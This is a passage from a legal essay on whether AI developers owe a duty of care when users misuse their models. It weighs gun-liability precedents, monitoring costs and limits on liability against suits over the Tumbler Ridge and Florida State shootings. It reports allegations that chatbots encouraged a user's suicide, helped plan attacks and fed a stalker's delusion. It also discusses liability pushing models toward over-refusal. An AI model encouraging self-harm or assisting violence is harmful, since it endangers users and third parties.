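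On the strict reading, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI had information connecting the second account to the banned user, or that the conversations on the second account were alarming enough by themselves. On the looser reading, they might only need to show that a careful company would have checked. OpenAI can cite a comment in the Third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid licenses.

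The gun cases don't settle whether a company has reason to know what its computers have recorded but no employee has read. A clerk watched Knapp fail to fill in a form. The Florida court used this to distinguish a Michigan case, Buczkowski v. McKay, in which the buyer took ammunition from a self-service shelf and the court found that the seller could not reasonably have foreseen the shooting. ChatGPT is mostly self-service, which favors OpenAI, but unlike a shelf, it keeps a record of what the customer said. If many of the 1,800 refusals that OpenAI cites came on the second account, the plaintiffs can argue that the company already had the information and didn't look at it.

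Entrustment has a clear advantage over the therapist argument because it doesn't require anyone to identify the victim in advance. Delana had warned the shop that her daughter might kill herself, but the person who died was the father. If OpenAI had reason to expect gun violence from the shooter, the people at a local school were plausibly among those she endangered.

The comparison with guns is weakest on causation. Knapp shot Kitchen with the rifle that K-Mart sold him, but the Tumbler Ridge shooter used guns that OpenAI had nothing to do with. The plaintiffs must therefore show that her conversations with ChatGPT contributed to the attack, by helping her plan it or encouraging her. OpenAI partly answers this by claiming that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 percent.

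### Two meanings of "dangerous instrumentality"

Courts often call a gun or a car a "dangerous instrumentality", and a plaintiff might argue that an AI model is one too. The phrase can mean two different things.

In Southern Cotton Oil v. Anderson (1920), the Florida Supreme Court held that someone who lets another person drive his car is liable for the driver's negligence, even if he chose the driver carefully. The victim doesn't have to prove anything about what the owner knew. A rule like this would greatly help someone suing the developer of a closed model, because the developer keeps the model and gives users permission to run it.

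A court seems unlikely to go that far. Florida judges made the rule for careless driving, and applying it to ChatGPT would make OpenAI liable for its users' wrongs even when it could not have prevented them. Other states have resisted automatic liability even for more obviously dangerous things. In Bridges v. Parrish (2013), which Ramakrishnan cites, the North Carolina Supreme Court refused to hold people liable merely for possessing a lawful but dangerous object that someone else took and used illegally. Florida's rule also depends on ownership, so it would be of little use against a developer that has published its model's weights for others to copy and run.

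More often the phrase means that greater danger calls for greater care. The Florida court used it this way in Kitchen, where it required people who deal in firearms to exercise the "highest degree of care". The same court held in United States v. Stevens (2008) that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Ramakrishnan relies on Stevens to argue that a developer could be liable for failing to protect a dangerous model's weights from theft.

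This looser meaning is the one that helps an AI claimant, because it lets her argue that a more capable model needs stronger safeguards without asking the court to hold the developer liable regardless of fault. But anthrax is dangerous in anyone's hands, while most people use a general-purpose model for tasks like drafting emails. The comparison with anthrax is reasonable for a model that can help design a new pathogen and weak for a chatbot that identified a gun in a photograph, as Joshi alleges ChatGPT did for the Florida gunman.

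### A duty to guard against misuse by anyone

Negligent entrustment doesn't apply to a developer that had no reason to suspect the particular user. In that case, the victim needs the broader claim that supplying the model creates the duty. The main statement of this claim comes from Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in a primer they wrote for RAND, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. They start from the general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, and say it applies to AI developers by default, even if no legislature ever passes a law about AI.

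They give a lot of weight to what the rest of the industry does. If most companies take a precaution, courts will usually treat a company's failure to take it as strong evidence of negligence. A developer therefore risks being found negligent if it skips common practices such as testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring how customers use a hosted model and protecting the weights from theft. They also suggest that safety-minded companies publicize their methods and adopt them formally through industry bodies, because this can raise the standard by which courts judge other companies.

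Industry practice helps prove that a developer was careless, but it doesn't establish that the developer owed a duty. A company's own rules are different from industry practice. K-Mart had a policy against selling guns to drunk customers, and the trial judge told the jury that breaking it was evidence of negligence. The appeals court held that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial. The Florida Supreme Court did not change that part of the decision. Plaintiffs who hope to use OpenAI's internal safety rules against it may face the same objection.

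In their primer, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey are less confident about misuse. They write that most American courts will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to cause harm if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. In practice, some courts require the harm to have been especially foreseeable, and some refuse liability even then. The three expect states to differ over AI as they have over guns. A developer whose model causes damage across the country might therefore face several expensive suits under different rules.

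Van der Merwe and colleagues' example of a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage shows how the broad claim would work. The worm's victims could not rely on Section 390, because the company knew nothing about the criminal who used its AI system. They would have to rely on the general duty and argue that releasing the system put the owners of vulnerable computers at risk. To show breach, they would point to competitors that checked for misuse and installed effective safeguards before release.

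Causation would be harder to prove in a real case than in the example, because the company would reply that the criminal could have used another developer's model. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make this reply harder to answer. The victims may not know which model the criminal used, particularly if it was open-weight and the developer has no logs.

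Courts sometimes help plaintiffs with this kind of problem. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This reasoning would fit the worm well. Ramakrishnan adds that judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

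The type of damage also matters. The worm in the example damages property, which the general duty covers. If it had only drained the victims' bank accounts, the rules that restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses might limit their claims.

### What has changed since 2024

When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, there was little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, so they had to rely on suits against other manufacturers for failing to protect their products against misuse. Plaintiffs have since brought a first wave of suits against AI developers, and the Garcia ruling let one proceed before the parties settled. California's legislature also found, in a 2025 law on advanced AI, that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". This is a statement of policy, not a ruling that developers owe a duty to any particular victim.

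Ramakrishnan is blunter about misuse in his 2026 article than in the 2024 primer, which stressed uncertainty. He now calls the view that developers should owe nothing for enabling misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible." As an example of industry opinion, he cites a post in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan doesn't say how far the liability should extend, and he accepts that judges may often need to narrow the duty.

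He may be able to influence the answer. The American Law Institute now has a project on civil liability for AI. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists him and Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, as the project's reporters, who draft its text.

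## The case against a broad duty: control, foreseeability and indeterminate liability

Gun manufacturers have already made most of the arguments that AI developers can make against a broad duty, and they won in New York in *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001). Relatives of shooting victims sued 49 handgun manufacturers in 1995, claiming that careless distribution supplied an illegal market in guns. Another plaintiff, Stephen Fox, joined after a friend shot him and left him permanently disabled. Nobody found the gun, but the friend had apparently bought it out of the trunk of a car. A jury ordered three manufacturers to pay damages to Fox and his mother. The federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, whether the manufacturers had owed a duty of care in marketing and distributing their guns, and the judges unanimously answered no.

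The manufacturers had argued that they had no control over the criminals and that a duty would expose them to limitless liability. OpenAI also argues in the Florida State University case that it could not have foreseen the crime.

### Control over the user and control over the model

A developer has no custody of its users and can't control what they do offline. Even its control over their accounts is limited. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, opened a second account.

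The New York court went further, saying that a defendant generally has no duty to control others "even where as a practical matter defendant can exercise such control." A plaintiff there can't win just by showing that OpenAI could have suspended a user. She must show that the company has a relationship that gives it actual control over the wrongdoer or obliges it to protect her.

Supporters of a duty can reply that the developer of a closed model controls the model, even if it doesn't control the user. It can monitor conversations, refuse requests and suspend accounts. If the victim's complaint is that ChatGPT helped plan an attack, OpenAI only had to control what ChatGPT produced. So the lack of control over users is a much stronger objection to the claim that OpenAI should have stopped the Tumbler Ridge shooter than to the claim that it should not have helped her.

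The court's reasons also fit a hosted chatbot poorly. A ChatGPT user deals directly with OpenAI, whereas a handgun passes from the manufacturer to a distributor and a retailer, and often through several later owners or a thief, before anyone commits a crime with it. OpenAI also has its users' conversations on its own systems, while the gun manufacturers had little chance of learning which dealers supplied criminals. The federal agency that traces crime guns didn't tell them the results, and the plaintiffs' own police experts didn't want manufacturers investigating, because that might disrupt criminal cases and endanger undercover officers.

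A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these powers. It arguably owes less as a result, since it has no continuing relationship with its users and no means of stopping them. In this respect it resembles Beretta more than OpenAI does. But when the victim's claim is about supplying the model, it seems better to judge the release itself, and to treat the later loss of control as a reason to take more care beforehand, just as someone lighting a firework should aim it carefully because he can't steer it afterwards. If losing control reduced the duty, a company that would have had to monitor a model could escape its duty by publishing it.

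Open release isn't always careless. Ramakrishnan describes staged release, in which a developer might first give a model to operators of critical infrastructure so they can fix vulnerabilities before attackers get it. He says Anthropic did something similar with a powerful recent model. He also points out that open weights allow independent safety research and may reduce the power of a few large companies. He adds that once many models can carry out cyberattacks, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers. A court would need to weigh these considerations as of the release date, because a decision that was careless one year could be reasonable the next.

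### Rewarding companies for not looking

If a developer has a duty to control only users it knows are dangerous, it can avoid the duty by not finding out. Lior worries about this, but she expects courts to reject wilful blindness, given the evidence that serious harm is already happening.

She may be right, but she is making a prediction, and wilful blindness doesn't cover every company that fails to look for misuse. Elsewhere in the law, it usually means that someone suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company that never built a monitoring system may not have suspected any particular user.

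Lior discusses a suit, Gavalas v. Google, in which the label would fit better. A father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini encouraged his son Jonathan to kill himself, and that Google never restricted the account although it was flagged 38 times in five weeks. The user here was the victim, but the problem of knowledge is the same. If the allegations are true, Google had a warning system and ignored it. Yet a company with no warning system would be in a stronger legal position than Google, and Lior worries that this gives companies an incentive not to build one.

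It would be better to treat monitoring as part of reasonable care, so that failing to monitor can be negligent. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that doesn't install readily available monitoring and so misses strong signs of distress in a user who then kills himself. He thinks courts should perhaps set a high bar for such claims but shouldn't rule them out.

Even then, part of the objection holds. Although a plaintiff can point to a precaution that other companies already take, she will struggle to identify a danger that only the developer's own research would have revealed. Ramakrishnan concedes that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He concludes that the government or credible independent experts must check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

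### What OpenAI could have foreseen in Florida

OpenAI staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before her attack. By contrast, Vandana Joshi's complaint over the Florida State shooting alleges that months of conversations with the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, never led ChatGPT to alert a human. OpenAI has told the federal court in the Northern District of Florida that it could not have known what he planned, Law360 reports. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued, so the question of what OpenAI could have foreseen will probably come up again.

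Joshi has answered publicly that "OpenAI knew this would happen", because it had happened before and was bound to happen again (Fortune, 2026). The same article reports that OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Her answer concerns the kind of harm, not this particular plan.

Her claim that it had happened before has some support. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a man who had blown up a truck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT in his preparations. But many of the attacks that people now associate with chatbots, including Tumbler Ridge, came later. A jury would have to judge OpenAI by what it should have anticipated up to April 2025.

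Florida law helps Joshi on this point, at least at the duty stage. In McCain v. Florida Power (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that duty depends on whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable "zone of risk" to others in general, while how the particular injury came about is a question of causation. If Joshi can show that running ChatGPT without better safeguards created such a zone, OpenAI's ignorance of the plan won't by itself defeat the duty. That ignorance is a much better answer to the claim that OpenAI should have warned someone, because a company can't warn of a threat it doesn't know about. Even if Joshi establishes a duty, OpenAI's free-speech defence or the federal immunity for websites could defeat her claim.

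### A million false alarms

A company with a billion users can be almost certain that some of them are planning violence and have no idea which ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the billion users are planning violence, and that an automated filter catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 dangerous users and about a million harmless ones, or roughly one dangerous user in every 10,000 flagged. If the company reported every flag, the police would find it very hard to pick out the 99 dangerous users from a million harmless people, including crime novelists and teenagers making bad jokes.

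That is a good argument against a duty to report every flagged user, but a weak one against any duty at all, because the company could review the flagged accounts before deciding what to do. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each account, the reviews would take about 170,000 hours, or a year's work for some 80 people, which a large developer could afford. Suppose the reviewers kept 90% of the true alarms and cleared 99.9% of the false ones. About 89 dangerous users and 1,000 harmless ones would remain, so about one in 12 would be dangerous. Suspending those accounts, or calling the police about the worst of them, looks far more reasonable than reporting everyone who was flagged.

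Real reviewers might do much worse. Lior expects many false positives because violent talk is so common online. The reviews would also invade the privacy of a million people who had done nothing wrong, since strangers would read their conversations. If nobody could pick out the dangerous users, reasonable care might not require a company to try. But this depends on evidence about filters and reviewers, which normally bears on breach, not duty.

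The arithmetic does little for OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where its staff had already read the shooter's conversations.

### Liability without limit

Benjamin Cardozo, then New York's chief judge, gave the classic warning about indeterminate liability in Ultramares v. Touche (1931), in which a lender sued over a careless audit it had relied on. He feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." Because any number of people might rely on a set of accounts, a moment's carelessness could bankrupt the accountant.

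The New York Court of Appeals applied the same concern to physical injury in Hamilton. It said that a defendant must owe a duty to the particular plaintiff, not just to society. A landlord owes care to tenants and visitors because that group is limited. In an earlier case, the court had refused to extend the duty to a passer-by whom an attacker dragged off the street into a building with broken locks, because millions of people use the city's sidewalks. A duty on gun manufacturers might similarly have extended to every victim of gun violence. The court also thought that the proposed reforms would prevent many lawful sales, which is close to the problem of false alarms, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that particular kinds of dealers supplied more of the guns used in crimes.

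However, the court said that a manufacturer might owe a duty not to sell to distributors it knew, or had reason to know, were regularly supplying gun traffickers. According to the New York Appellate Digest, a lower New York appeals court distinguished Hamilton in Williams v. Beemiller because the Hamilton plaintiffs had been unable to connect specific manufacturers to the criminals. Plaintiffs suing an AI developer can use chat logs to make that connection, at least if the model is closed.

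Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks (2023) may be a greater problem for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, because it comes from the California Supreme Court. Kuciemba said he had caught COVID-19 at work through his employer's carelessness and infected his wife, who became severely ill. The court accepted that an employer could foresee such infections, but held that employers owed no duty to workers' households because the burden on employers and the number of possible suits would be too great. In Kesner v. Superior Court (2016), the same court had recognized a duty to household members who breathed in asbestos from workers' clothes. So California judges can accept a large class of plaintiffs if it has clear limits.

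A school shooting has a definite set of victims. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI faced just over 50 consumer-harm suits in early September, including 30 new ones about Tumbler Ridge. That is not many for a company of its size, though a ruling for the plaintiffs would encourage more.

A computer worm or an engineered virus would be much closer to Kuciemba, since it could spread from one victim to the next with no obvious stopping point. The doctrine then has a strange result, because a developer might owe a duty to the victims of a small attack but not to those of an enormous one, even though the larger danger calls for more care.

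Legislatures can also overrule the courts. In 2001 the California Supreme Court decided Merrill v. Navegar for a gun manufacturer, relying on a state statute that protected the industry. As *A Farewell to Arms* (2013) recounts, lawmakers repealed the statute the next year and declared that designing, distributing and marketing guns were "not exempt" from the duty of ordinary care. (The federal statute of 2005 later restored much of the protection.)

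OpenAI wants British Columbia law to govern the Tumbler Ridge suits, and Weichel quotes its argument that the province's courts and jurors are "best suited" to decide them. If that law applies, the duty analysis will be different. Under Cooper v. Hobart (2001), a Canadian judge facing a new kind of negligence claim first asks whether the harm was foreseeable and the parties' relationship close enough. If so, the judge considers whether policy reasons, including indeterminate liability, outweigh the duty. In Childs v. Desormeaux (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty of care to a teenager whom a drunk guest injured on the road. But bars do owe a duty to other road users, partly because they profit from selling drinks and can monitor their customers. OpenAI resembles a bar more than a party host in both respects.

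### Tools that almost everyone uses well

Comment h to Section 19 of the Third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, concedes that some people who buy cars will drive them badly and that some who buy guns will misuse them. But it would be "troublesome", the comment says, to let juries decide every claim that a shop should have screened its customers. Judges should first consider the policy consequences when deciding whether a duty exists, though the comment does not say that every such claim must fail.

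In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches a beginner to code so well that he learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. In another, a university carelessly retrains a copy of a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that the developer should have to pay merely because it supplied the model, though the university might have to. He allows for a different answer if the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

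These examples are objections to strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. They are weaker objections to a duty of care, because the developer in each may not have been careless and could win on breach. But winning after years of litigation is expensive, and Ramakrishnan accepts that this cost, along with the risk of jury error, may justify dismissing many misuse claims early, sometimes by ruling that there was no duty.

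His deeper argument is that a developer can't charge for all the good its model does, since much of it goes to people who never pay the company. If it must pay for all the harm, it will hold back useful things. He imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the company pays whenever someone uses the answer to hurt himself, it will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if providing the answer was unjustified. He adds that a general-purpose model has so many possible misuses that a developer would struggle to foresee them or buy insurance against them.

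Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI, responds that if AI development benefits the public, the government should subsidize it with grants, tax credits or prizes and still make developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the incentive to refuse a particular question. A subsidy precise enough to do so would be very hard to run.

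Weil's case is stronger for capabilities such as designing new pathogens, where the damage could be vast and outsiders may be unable to prove what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan doubts that judges would accept even this narrower version, because they have generally refused to impose strict liability on sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users. He also thinks that deciding which hacking abilities count as abnormally dangerous would require the same judgments about risk and benefit that negligence already requires.

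Andrew Ng would instead put liability on applications, not base models. The university example shows the appeal of this, because the university was much better placed to test its diagnostic tool. But ChatGPT is itself an application, so Ng's rule wouldn't obviously protect OpenAI in any of the shooting cases. It would mostly protect companies that publish models for others to build on. And if a criminal used a base model directly to write a worm, the victims could sue only the criminal.

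### Ways to limit the duty

A court worried about indeterminate liability could recognize a duty but limit it to cases where the company actually knew the user was dangerous. That limit would meet much of the objection about foreseeability and would probably leave the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs with a claim, but not Joshi. It would also give companies the strongest reason not to monitor users, unless the court treated a refusal to monitor as equivalent to knowledge.

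Requiring an identifiable victim would narrow the duty further. The woman in the San Francisco stalking case would have a good claim, because she says OpenAI had flagged her ex-boyfriend and failed to warn the people named in his chats (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). The victims of both school shootings would probably lose. This limit makes sense for a duty to warn, because a warning has to go to someone, but it makes little sense for a duty not to help with an attack, because the developer can refuse to help without knowing who the target is.

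Limiting the duty to physical injury would exclude claims for stolen cryptocurrency and many of the other claims that could create indeterminate liability, but it would not exclude claims for illness and death in a pandemic, which could also be indeterminate in number.

The most useful way to limit the duty may be to specify what it requires. A judge could hold that a developer of a closed model must review accounts that its systems flag for planned violence and take reasonable steps to keep banned users from returning. For an open-weight model, the duty could be to test for dangerous capabilities before release. The number of possible victims would stay large, but companies would know in advance what they had to do, and those that had done it could ask for early dismissal of a lawsuit. But judges know little about AI safety, and the right precautions change quickly, so a list that was sensible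 in 2026 could soon be out of date.
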